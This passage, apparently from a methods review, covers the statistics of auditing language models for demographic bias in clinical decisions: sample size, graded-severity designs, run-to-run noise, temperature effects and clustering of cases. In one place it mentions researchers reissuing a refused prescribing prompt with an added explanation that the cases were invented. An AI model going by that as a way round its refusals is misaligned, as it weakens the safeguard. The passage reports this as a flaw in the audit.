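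Solving the formula for the difference instead of the sample size gives the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true difference that a design would detect with 80% power. It is roughly 2.8√(π/n). Young and Matthews propose that every clinical audit report this figure. Readers can use it to see what a null result can rule out.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports a similar figure for rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran had five models rank sets of four applicants or patients whose names suggested different races. They wanted to rule out a disparity of 0.067 rank positions, the largest that an earlier study had found. With their triage rankings, they could not detect a disparity smaller than 0.232 positions. Since precision improves with the square root of the sample size, ruling out 0.067 would take about (0.232/0.067)², or 12, times as much data. For hiring,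 they collected 12,000 more ranked applications and could then rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions.

### The graded-severity design

McNemar's test shows whether a disparity exists, but the size of that disparity in percentage points depends on which cases the auditor chooses. To estimate the threshold shift, the auditor can show each case at several severities and fit a curve for each group. Psychologists similarly plot how often people choose an answer against the strength of a stimulus, and *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) calls this curve a psychometric function.

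For oxygen saturation, the auditor leaves the reading blank in each case, fills it in with 89%, 90% and so on up to 95%, and shows every version under both identities. The next step is a *logistic regression*, which fits S-shaped curves by assuming that the logarithm of the odds of a decision follows a straight line:

log-odds = α + β_severity × s + β_group × g

Here *s* is the saturation, and *g* is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the comparison group. The threshold is the saturation at which the odds are even and the log-odds are therefore zero. For the reference group that is −α/β_severity, and for the comparison group it is −(α + β_group)/β_severity. The difference between them is the threshold shift:

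shift = −β_group / β_severity

In the oxygen example, each extra point of saturation lowers the log-odds of immediate assessment by 2, so β_severity is −2, and β_group is −0.4. The shift is −(−0.4)/(−2), or −0.2, so the model's saturation threshold for immediate assessment is 0.2 points lower for group B.

This analysis needs about as many answers as McNemar's test. When both groups appear at the same severities, the estimate of β_group also depends on the difference in their total number of "yes" answers, and for cases spread over ten points both methods need about 1,960 pairs. But this analysis gives the result in clinical units, so another auditor with different cases could compare it with their own.

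The auditor can also test for the difference in spread that Heckman and Siegelman warned about by letting β_severity differ between the groups. The two thresholds are then still meaningful, but a single shift no longer describes the whole disparity. In either case, the analysis has to treat the seven saturations of one story as related observations, not as seven independent stories.

Asking the model for a severity score instead of a yes or no might seem to extract more information from each run. In practice, models use very little of the scale. The models in Young and Matthews's pain audit gave only two to four different severity values. Scores can also hide a disparity in the decision. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), a model's average severity score stayed between 7.7 and 8.0 in six languages, but it recommended the emergency room in 9 of 30 runs in English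 and in none of 30 in Hindi. (Thirty runs are enough only for a gap of that size. The 95% interval for English runs from 17% to 48%.)

### Where to put the cases

For the logistic curve, the information one answer gives about the threshold is proportional to P(1 − P), where *P* is the probability of the decision. This is largest at the threshold, where *P* is one half. With *w* = 0.5, an answer one point of saturation away gives 42% as much information as one at the threshold, an answer two points away 7%, and an answer three points away 1%. If the threshold is 92%, it therefore takes about 14 answers at 90% to match one at 92%.

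Putting every case at the cut-off is therefore the best design if the auditor knows where the cut-off is, but the worst if the auditor guesses wrong. The table gives the number of pairs needed to detect the 0.2-point shift when the cases are centered on the true cut-off and when they are centered three points away from it.

| Spread of cases | Signed difference when centered | Discordant pairs when centered | Pairs needed when centered | Pairs needed when three points off |
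|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points | 2.0 points | 10% | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Four points | 4.8 points | 24% | about 820 | about 6,600 |
| All at one saturation | 10.0 points | 50% | about 400 | about 40,000 |

Guessing a model's threshold from guidelines is risky, because the model may act at a different threshold from the one a guideline recommends. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely an emergency had to be before a model would send the patient to hospital. This threshold varied substantially among 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and it could change when the same model reasoned for longer.

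A short pilot can locate the cut-off precisely enough to center a four-point spread on it. Ten reference-group vignettes at each whole-number saturation from 86% to 98% would take 130 runs and give a standard error of about 0.2 points. The auditor should then collect new answers for both groups. Some saturations will have looked borderline in the pilot only by chance, and reusing those answers for the reference group alone could create a false gap between the groups.

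Concentrating the cases on the steep part of the curve also has a drawback that no sample-size formula includes. These cases show that a shift exists, but few real patients may fall in that range, so the auditor has to weight the results before estimating how many patients the shift affects.

### Exaggeration in underpowered audits

An audit with too few pairs will usually miss a small disparity. If it does find a significant difference, the estimate is likely to be too large, because only estimates inflated by chance are large enough to reach significance. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) measures this inflation with the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. It also calculates how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign, which in an audit would mean identifying the wrong group as disadvantaged.

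A survey of 2,972 people found that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter, with a p-value of 0.015. The survey's standard error was 3.3 points, and other research on births suggests that any true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a survey of this size would have a 4.9% chance of a significant result in the right direction and a 1.1% chance of one in the wrong direction. About 19% of significant results would therefore be in the wrong direction, and significant results would on average overstate the size of the difference about eightfold.

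Card and colleagues simulated the same problem for matched pairs. They drew 500 imaginary questions on which one system alone was right 6% of the time and the other alone 4% of the time, ran McNemar's test, and repeated this many times. The significant results overstated the true 2-point difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions the factor was 1.1.

A bell-curve approximation extends their example to other sample sizes, again with a true difference of 2 points and 10% of pairs discordant:

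| Pairs | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3.8 | 5% |
| 200 | 15% | 2.8 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 29% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 1.4 | almost none |
| 1,960 | 80% | 1.1 | almost none |

With 100 pairs, an estimate has to be above about 6 points to be significant, so an auditor who detects this 2-point difference will report at least three times its true size. Estimates with the wrong sign are a much smaller problem and matter only in very small audits. Clinical trials also often have low power. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts their median power at 13%, which implies an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9.

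These calculations require a plausible true effect, which Gelman and Carlin say must come from outside the study. An auditor who finds a 6-point gap in 100 pairs and then calculates the power to detect 6 points will get a reassuring answer because the calculation uses an inflated estimate. A pilot audit is a poor source for δ, though it is a reasonable one for π.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two measures help little in designing studies, and that researchers should test whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum instead of whether it is exactly zero. Such a test suits audits well, since a large enough audit might detect a difference too small to affect anyone's care. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman wrote that he wouldn't typically use these tools himself, because he doesn't want to summarize results by statistical significance at all. The exaggeration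 arises only when somebody picks out the significant results. If auditors published every estimate with its interval, the average would be about right.

### When to simulate

The sample-size formula relies on a bell curve, and it becomes unreliable when few discordant pairs are likely. For example, for the model that always gives the same answer, the formula gives a sample size of 390 pairs, of which about eight would be discordant, all in the same direction. Four such pairs are enough for significance in the ordinary McNemar's test (p = 0.046), so its true power would be about 95% instead of 80%. The exact test requires six, and its power would be about 79%. For simple designs like this, statistical software can calculate power from the exact probabilities, and SAS's *The POWER Procedure* does so by default.

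More complicated designs need a simulation. The formula assumes that pairs are independent, which is false if the auditor shows one story at seven severities or runs each vignette five times and takes a majority vote. It also doesn't account for checking the data every hundred pairs and stopping at the first significant result, or for using a stricter significance level because the audit compares many groups. It doesn't give the precision of a threshold shift when each story has its own cut-off.

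Card and colleagues describe a general method that handles all of these. The auditor writes a short program that generates simulated answers under stated assumptions, such as a cut-off for each story, a value of *w* and a shift of 0.2 points. The program applies the planned analysis to them and records whether the difference is significant and in the right direction. After a few thousand repetitions, the share of successes is the power. The same output gives the exaggeration ratio and the frequency of wrong signs. The assumptions may be wrong, so they advise trying a range of them. None of their simulations took more than a few minutes on a laptop.

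### Audits that varied severity

No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated a separate threshold for each demographic group from cases of graded severity, although several came close. *DeVisE* (2025) changed both the vital signs and the demographic details in clinical notes. Most models predicted longer hospital stays and a higher risk of death as the vital signs worsened. But *DeVisE* measured how far each change moved the predictions, not the severity at which a decision changed.

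*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) used something close to a graded design for mortgages. It tested Google's Gemma-3 model on 1,500 pairs of applications with Black or White names, spread over 20 ranges of credit score, and found no racial gap in approvals. But it estimated the gap separately within each range, leaving about 75 pairs per estimate. If 10% of pairs were discordant, 75 pairs could detect only gaps of about 10 percentage points or more. Fitting a single shift to all 1,500 pairs would have been much more sensitive.

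They also recorded the model's internal score for "approve" minus its score for "deny", and again found no gap. An auditor with access to such scores does not have to infer a probability from yes-or-no answers. In the oxygen example, the scores of the two vignettes would differ by 0.4 in every pair, so a handful of pairs would be enough to detect the shift. This works only when the model answers at once, because if it writes out its reasoning first, the final scores depend on whatever reasoning it produced.

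Yamin and colleagues estimated a threshold for each model, but not for separate demographic groups. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. They then used a logistic regression of the recommendations on the probabilities to estimate the probability at which the model switched to recommending emergency care. If a missed emergency is weighted ten times as heavily as a needless visit, the model should switch at 1 in 11, or about 9%.

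Fitting this method separately for men and women could help show whether a model's risk estimate or its threshold differs between them, which was unclear for Wong's headache patients. The answer's reliability would depend on the stated probabilities, which were poorly calibrated for most of the models.

The data for such an analysis already exist. Yamin and colleagues have published every probability and recommendation for 1,248 vignettes that varied the patient's race and sex. The vignettes come from only 78 clinical scenarios, each repeated under 16 conditions, so a comparison by race or sex would be less precise than one based on 1,248 independent vignettes.

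## Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt

The number of pairs an audit needs depends heavily on how often the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. Auditors can measure this noise by sending one prompt many times. They can also reduce it in several ways, but some of these change the decisions that the audit is about.

### How a model picks an answer

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the decoder converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service model that chooses between four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The decoder divides each score by the *temperature*, a number the user can set, raises *e* to the result, and rescales the four values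 so that they add up to 1. The top action gets a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so decoders usually take the token with the highest score.

For a one-token answer of yes or no, the formula reduces to

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_yes − z_no)/T))

where *z* is a token's score and *T* is the temperature. This is the S-shaped curve of the oxygen example, and the temperature sets its width. If *w* is 0.5 points of saturation at a temperature of 1, it is 0.25 points at a temperature of 0.5. At temperature 0, the model applies its cut-off exactly.

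The random draws come from a formula that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same *seed*. The decoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the next number. If both vignettes of a pair use the same seed, as in Young and Matthews's pain audit, they get the same numbers. With one-token answers, the two decisions then differ only when the number falls between the two vignettes' probabilities. At a saturation of 92%, where the two groups' chances are 50% and 40%, a shared seed would cut the flip rate from 50% to 10% and leave the signed difference at 10 points. Most of this advantage can disappear when the model writes an explanation first, because once the two explanations differ by a word, the same random numbers select unrelated tokens.

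### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat

A model at temperature 0 makes no random draws, but on a shared server it can still give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits, for example, adds 1,230 and 23.4 and gets 1,250. Because each addition rounds, the total of a long list can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

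A model's scores come from a huge number of such sums. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and to save time they split up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The scores for a prompt therefore vary slightly from run to run, because the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a processor repeating the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time, so the variation doesn't come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought.

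Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are especially vulnerable to this variation because a rounding difference at an early token can change the rest of the chain.

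*Batch-invariant kernels*, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, remove the problem. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding them to SGLang, a widely used server program, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the remaining overhead at about 34%. A different system, *LLM-42* (2026), lets the server run at full speed, then checks the tokens and redoes any that fail, so only the requests that need repeatability require extra work.

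Auditors can use these tools when they run an open-weight model themselves, but with a company's hosted model they depend on the company's settings. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's hosted service with fixed seeds over thousands of completions, and the outputs still diverged occasionally, mostly at a small number of token positions.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that rounding can change the chosen token only when the two highest scores are almost equal. In an audit, those are the cases at the model's threshold, which are also the ones that reveal a small shift in it. There is no obvious reason for rounding to favor one group. But an auditor who runs all the men's vignettes in the morning and all the women's at night could mistake a change in the server, or an unannounced update to the model, for a disparity.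 Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise interleaving the two groups' vignettes in random order and recording the time of each run.

### Sixteen cases, ten runs each

Bellibatlu and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of the noise floor in a clinical setting. They tested models as agents that assigned a patient a triage level, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided on admission and intensive care, prescribed pain relief, and wrote up the referral and follow-up. The researchers scored six yes-or-no decisions from this sequence.

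The researchers wrote sixteen cases, including clear, intermediate and borderline ones, and ran each ten times with identical wording. Ten runs make 45 pairs of runs for each case and decision. If 3 of the 10 runs return yes, 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs differ. Across all cases and decisions, the answers of the main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, differed in 374 of 4,320 pairs, a noise floor of 8.7% (95% interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

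The floor depended strongly on the decision. It was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care, 2.5% for any opioid, about 7.5% for both referral and a high-urgency triage level, 14.2% for admission and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The last decision may be noisy because the prompt gave no criteria for it, so the model could have applied different ones from run to run. Excluding that decision, the overall floor was 6.8%.

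Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 had the same outcome in all ten runs. In the other 21, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

| Model | Runs | Noise floor | 95% interval | Least stable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 10 | 2.5% | 0.4–5.5% | controlled-substance caution |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 6.7% | 3.7–9.6% | controlled-substance caution |
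| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 8.7% | 5.6–11.7% | controlled-substance caution |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 9.5% | 6.8–12.6% | high-urgency triage |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 21.5% | 18.1–24.8% | high-urgency triage |
| Phi-3 mini | 10 | 23.7% | 19.4–28.4% | referral |

The two smallest models have the highest and lowest floors, so size doesn't predict the floor here. A low floor isn't a sign of quality either, since a model that always made the same mistake would have a floor of zero. The four models other than Claude are small enough to run on a laptop, and the software that called the two Claude models didn't reveal their temperature, so the figures are weak evidence about the floor of a current frontier model in a hospital. They do show that an auditor can't use one model's floor for another model, or a single floor for every decision.

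Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated the disagreement in three of the four laptop models and reduced it from 23.8% to 2.7% in Phi-3 mini. The researchers also tested a hosted model, gpt-oss-20b, through the company Groq. Its floor fell from 10.0% at temperature 1 to 2.4% at temperature 0. Over the 400 calls at temperature 0, the service returned 48 different system fingerprints (codes that identify the server's configuration).

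They also compared majority votes from separate sets of runs. Claude Haiku's floor fell from 8.7% for single runs to 6.3% for votes of three and 5.3% for votes of five. Votes of five removed only 39% of the disagreement, with a wide interval of 18% to 64%. Voting helps more when the model usually gives the same answer than when its answers are closely split. If the model says yes 10% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time and two five-run votes less than 2%. If it says yes 40% of the time, the figures are 48% and 43%, and at 50% voting makes no difference.

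### A noisy pilot and a moving sample size

Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran a pilot that did change the patient's identity, with four cases and one run per vignette. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, while repeating the reference vignette word for word changed 5. Without that repeat, the 6 changes would have looked like a disparity. Switching a White man's insurance from private to Medicaid changed no decisions.

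The comparison with the repeat was also flawed, because the two prescribing prompts differed in more than the patient. The model had refused the first request to prescribe for the reference patient, and the researchers had reissued it with an added explanation that the cases were invented. They do not claim that the pilot showed a disparity.

The researchers first measured the floor by running four cases ten times each, which gave 13.6%. They later revised it to 8.7%, which raised the number of cases needed for their target of 25 expected discordant pairs from 184 to 289. If they used a separate floor for each decision, the number would range from 140 for controlled-substance caution to 1,125 for intensive care.

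If an auditor plans by power, the same revision instead lowers the number of pairs needed to detect a 2-point signed difference, from about 2,670 to about 1,700. Aiming for a fixed number of discordant pairs gives a noisy model a smaller audit, which seems backwards.

Sixteen cases may also be too few to estimate the floor reliably. When the researchers recalculated it from the first 4, 8, 12 and 16 cases in a random order, they got 3.9%, 6.2%, 9.4% and 8.7%.

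A model's overall rates can be stable across runs while its individual decisions change. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an audit by Omar and colleagues, who ran 100 vignettes five times on nine models and found no significant difference between the repetitions. If a model admits 50 of 100 patients in each run, the totals match even if it admits a different 50 each time.

### Why the flip rate hides small effects

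The expected flip rate is the average floor of the two vignettes plus δ², where δ = q − p and *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a yes for the reference and comparison patients. The chance of a flip is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq. The two floors are 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), and their average is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this average from the chance of a flip leaves p² + q² − 2pq = (q − p)² = δ².

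Suppose a change of identity raises the probability of a decision from 0.50 to 0.60. Two runs of the reference vignette disagree 50% of the time, and two runs of the changed vignette disagree 48% of the time. These floors average 49%, and the squared difference in probability adds 1 percentage point, so the expected flip rate between the two vignettes is 50%, the same as between two runs of the reference vignette.

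If the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the flip rate is 46%, which is below the reference vignette's floor of 48% because the model's decisions vary less for the comparison patient. An auditor who measured only the reference floor would see fewer flips than expected from chance and might declare the model fair.

The error can also go the other way. In the simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, most decisions had probabilities near 0 or 1. Adding 10 percentage points to every case raised the average flip rate from 7.8% to 12.2%, but the squared term accounted for only 0.7 points of the increase. The rest came from noisier answers for the comparison patients. They therefore recommend measuring the floor for both groups and testing the direction of the flips separately.

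For the shift from 0.50 to 0.60, McNemar's test needs about 390 pairs for 80% power, but telling a flip rate of 50% from one of 49% takes about 19,600 pairs, even if the auditor knows the floor exactly. Fair models and many unfair ones can therefore be expected to have flip rates within the floor.

### More cases or more runs

An auditor with a fixed budget can add new cases or repeat runs of existing ones. Repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty from randomness in the answers, while new cases also reduce the uncertainty that arises because identity may matter more in one case than in another. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect across cases, *N* the number of cases, and *K* the number of runs of each vignette.

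1. The share of yes answers in *K* runs of one vignette has a variance of p(1 − p)/K.
2. The difference between the two vignettes of a case has the variances of both, which is close to 2p(1 − p)/K when their probabilities are similar.
3. The true effect varies from case to case, which adds τ².
4. Averaging over *N* independent cases divides the total by *N*.

The variance of the average signed difference is therefore

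[τ² + 2·mean p(1 − p)/K] / N

The second term in the bracket, before the division by *K*, is the noise floor averaged over cases. The minimum detectable difference is about 2.8 times the square root of the whole expression. With Claude Haiku's floor of 0.087, and with τ set at 0.05 purely for illustration (nobody measured it for these cases), the results are:

| Cases | Runs per vignette | Total runs | Minimum detectable difference |
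|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.7 points |
| 500 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.8 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 5,000 | 1.7 points |
| 500 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.6 points |

For the same number of runs, new cases are always at least as good as repeats, because they reduce both kinds of uncertainty. Here they are only slightly better, since τ² is 0.0025 and the floor is 35 times as large. Repeats are therefore useful when new cases take a lot of work, for instance when a clinician has to write or check each one, but not when the auditor has thousands of suitable hospital records.

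The formula also gives the best number of runs. If preparing a case costs *c* and running both of its vignettes once costs *r*, the most precise audit for the money uses

K = √(floor × c / (τ² × r))

With the figures above, if a case costs 100 times as much as a pair of runs, the best number of runs per vignette is about 59. If τ were 0.20 instead of 0.05, it would be about 15. Estimating τ in a pilot takes at least two runs of each vignette, because the auditor can't separate real differences between cases from random variation in the answers with only one.

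*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for comparing two language models on a set of test questions. In one of its examples, with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) used millions of answers to real tests to measure the noise from randomness in the answers and from the choice of questions. Randomness in the answers usually contributed more when two models answered the same questions. The imbalance is probably greater in a demographic audit, which compares a model with itself on two nearly identical prompts.

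A threshold shift makes τ larger than zero even when the shift is the same in every case, because it affects only patients near the cut-off. In the oxygen example, with *w* at 0.5 and cases spread over ten points of saturation, the effect ranges from almost nothing to 10 percentage points, and τ is about 3 points. Detecting the 0.2-point shift takes about 1,960 cases with one run per vignette, but about 410 with five. The total number of runs is nearly the same, but the auditor has to find only about a fifth as many cases.

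Auditors should not count repeated runs as new cases when drawing conclusions about a wider target population, because doing so understates the standard error. For example, if τ is 0.20 and the auditor runs 16 cases ten times each, treating the runs as 160 independent pairs gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points instead of the correct 5.5. If the question is only how the model treats these 16 patients, τ drops out of the formula, and ten runs of one case are as useful as one run of each of ten cases.

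### Voting and temperature 0 change the policy

Averaging the runs of a vignette estimates how often a patient like this one would get the decision. Taking a majority vote estimates something else, the decision of a system that asks the model five times and follows the majority. Temperature 0 is another system again. The differences can be large, as four pairs of probabilities show, each 10 points apart (the last column assumes a one-token answer):

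| Chance of "yes" for the two patients | Difference, single runs | Difference, votes of five | Difference, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 19 points | 100 points |
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | 18 points | a tie for the first patient |
| 30% and 20% | 10 points | 11 points | 0 points |
| 15% and 5% | 10 points | 2.5 points | 0 points |

Voting exaggerates disparities when a decision is close and shrinks them when one outcome is rare, and temperature 0 has the same effects in their most extreme form. A hospital that uses single sampled answers would treat the fourth pair of patients 15% and 5% of the time, but an audit at temperature 0 would find that neither is ever treated.

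Miller advises researchers not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behavior and can make the results more variable. For example, if a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature 0 rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. The added variance is less serious in a matched audit, because most cases round the same way for both patients. In the oxygen audit, temperature 0 would cut the number of pairs needed to about a fifth and would leave the average difference unchanged if cases are spread evenly on both sides of the cut-off. But if all the cases are between 93% and 95%, the audit would find no difference at temperature 0, even though sampled answers at 93% differ by 3.6 points.

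Voting and temperature 0 can also give different answers. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) explains that an answer can be the most probable overall because many lines of reasoning lead to it, even if none of them is especially likely. A vote over many runs finds that answer. Temperature 0 picks the most likely token at each step, which produces a single line of reasoning that may lead to a different answer.

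The audit should therefore use the hospital's settings. If the hospital's system takes votes or runs at temperature 0, the audit should too, though Bellibatlu and colleagues would still have the auditor measure the floor under those settings. If the system samples single answers, the auditor can reduce noise without changing the policy by running each vignette several times and averaging the results.

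### Reading the probabilities directly

For some models the auditor can skip the sampling and read the probability of "yes" from the decoder, much as Tripathy and Buckmann read a model's scores for mortgage approvals. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) did this with Anthropic's Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decisions, on subjects including loans, visas, job offers, an organ transplant and a medical test. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races in each decision gave 9,450 prompts.

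"Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions" recorded, for each prompt, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, which summed to over 99% on average. It divided the probability of "yes" by that sum and converted the result to log-odds. A regression then estimated the effect of each identity relative to a 60-year-old White man, allowing the effect to vary between decisions. Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and all the non-White groups, and disfavored people over 60. The effects of race and gender were smaller when a name implied them than when the prompt stated them.

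They chose log-odds because a probability already near 0 or 1 can't move much closer to it. If the reference patient already gets a "yes" 95% of the time, a preference for another group can add at most 5 percentage points. In the oxygen example, the log-odds differ by 0.4 at every saturation, but detecting the difference from sampled answers at a saturation of 88% would take more than 200,000 pairs.

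With the random answers gone, only the variation between cases remains. This is equivalent to running every vignette an unlimited number of times, so 500 cases with τ at 0.05 could detect a difference of 0.6 points. But a method this sensitive also picks up tiny responses to wording, which makes controls such as an irrelevant personal detail more important. A gap in log-odds far from the threshold may also have no consequences for patients. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the probabilities aren't perfectly repeatable, because rounding on the server changes them too.

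As with the mortgage scores, the more serious limitation concerns models that reason before they answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes the probability of such a model's answer as a sum over everything it might think first:

P(yes | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(yes | prompt, reasoning)

The auditor cannot calculate the probability of a decision by adding up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that leads to it, because there are far too many. The auditor could force the model to answer immediately and read the probability of that answer, but this is the probability of a decision made without reasoning, and nobody plans to use the model that way.

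The auditor could also let the model reason and then read the probability of each answer at the end. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) treats this probability as changing with every step of the reasoning, and by the last step one answer may be nearly certain. Suppose 60% of the chains conclude that the patient needs immediate assessment and then give "yes" a probability of 99%, while the rest conclude the opposite and give it 1%. The true probability of "yes" is 59.8%, but any single reading is 99% or 1%. Averaging these readings over many runs gives a variance only about 4% lower than counting the answers.

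The auditor therefore still needs repeated runs for a reasoning model. They are also needed for an agent like the one Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, whose choice of painkiller can depend on which tests it ordered and whether it admitted the patient.

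## Audits on small sets of written cases

Good clinical cases are expensive to write, but running a language model on them is cheap. In the larger part of their pain audit, Young and Matthews collected 58,080 answers about 56 written cases, and the answers from commercially hosted models cost $14.68 in total. The answers show precisely how the models treat those 56 patients, but the sample for estimating how a model treats patients in pain in general is still only 56.

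### Cases as a random sample

The psychologist Herbert H. Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Suppose researchers time people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. By luck, one set of words will be slightly easier than the other, and with enough readers that difference will become statistically significant. The difference is real for those 40 words, but it may not hold for nouns and verbs in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the readers or only the words as a sample gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should.

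Judd, Westfall and Kenny found the same problem in social psychology, where participants often respond to a few photographs of Black and White faces. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), they recommend a *mixed model*, a regression that treats both the participants and the photographs as samples from larger populations.

Counterfactual pairs solve part of the problem, because both groups get the same stories. But identity may matter more in one story than in another. With Wong's headache patients, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a large gap between men and women at age 25 that was gone by age 38, so repeating the test at one age, however many times, would not have revealed the result at the other.

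### The limit on repeats

Survey statisticians measure the cost of related observations with the *design effect*. If each case supplies *m* pairs, the variance of the average difference is larger than it would be with a separate case for every pair, by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the variation between pairs that comes from differences between cases. With one run of each vignette per pair, it equals τ²/(τ² + noise floor), where τ is again the standard deviation of the true effect across cases. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the number of independent pairs they are worth. For *N* cases, that is

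Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

which approaches N/ρ as *m* grows and never exceeds it. With Claude Haiku's noise floor of 8.7% and τ at 20 percentage points, ρ is 0.31. Six cases are then worth at most 19 independent pairs, whether the auditor runs each vignette 50 times or 50,000 times.

The table gives the smallest average difference an audit could detect with 80% power if it ran every vignette an unlimited number of times.

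| Cases | τ = 5 points | τ = 10 points | τ = 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 points | 14 points | 29 points |
| 30 | 2.6 points | 5.3 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 2.0 points | 4.0 points | 8.1 points |
| 500 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how clustering affects scores on a mathematics test whose problems are variants of a limited number of templates. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. An ordinary 95% interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% with ten. Demographic differences probably cluster less than scores do, because subtracting one answer from the other removes most of the effect of a case's difficulty.

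Auditors can use *clustered standard errors*, which account for the correlation between answers about the same case. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that using them tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. But the method tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that about 50 clusters are needed, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. On Qiu's ten templates, intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu got much better intervals by estimating ρ from other questions beforehand. An auditor with few cases could similarly take τ from an earlier, larger audit of the same decision.

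### Six pain cases

Young and Matthews's first study used six cases: a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone, a sickle cell crisis, a back injury, a migraine and the day after an appendix operation. A language model helped draft them and Young edited them, but no clinician reviewed them. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. Young and Matthews then replaced the rating with a description of behavior, such as pacing the room.

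The vignettes indicated identity either with an explicit label, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", or with a name cue, which gave only a name and an age. The audit used both because a model trained to be careful about race might be less careful when only a name suggests it. Each identity had two names, such as Lakisha Washington and Tamika Jefferson for Black women. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a class of painkiller. With five runs per vignette, each comparison with White men had 30 pairs under explicit labels and 60 under name cues.

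No difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Young and Matthews calculated that the study could detect differences of 4 to 14 percentage points in strong-opioid recommendations if the pairs were treated as independent. When they treated the six cases as the sample, the 95% intervals extended as far as 25 points below zero and 20 points above it.

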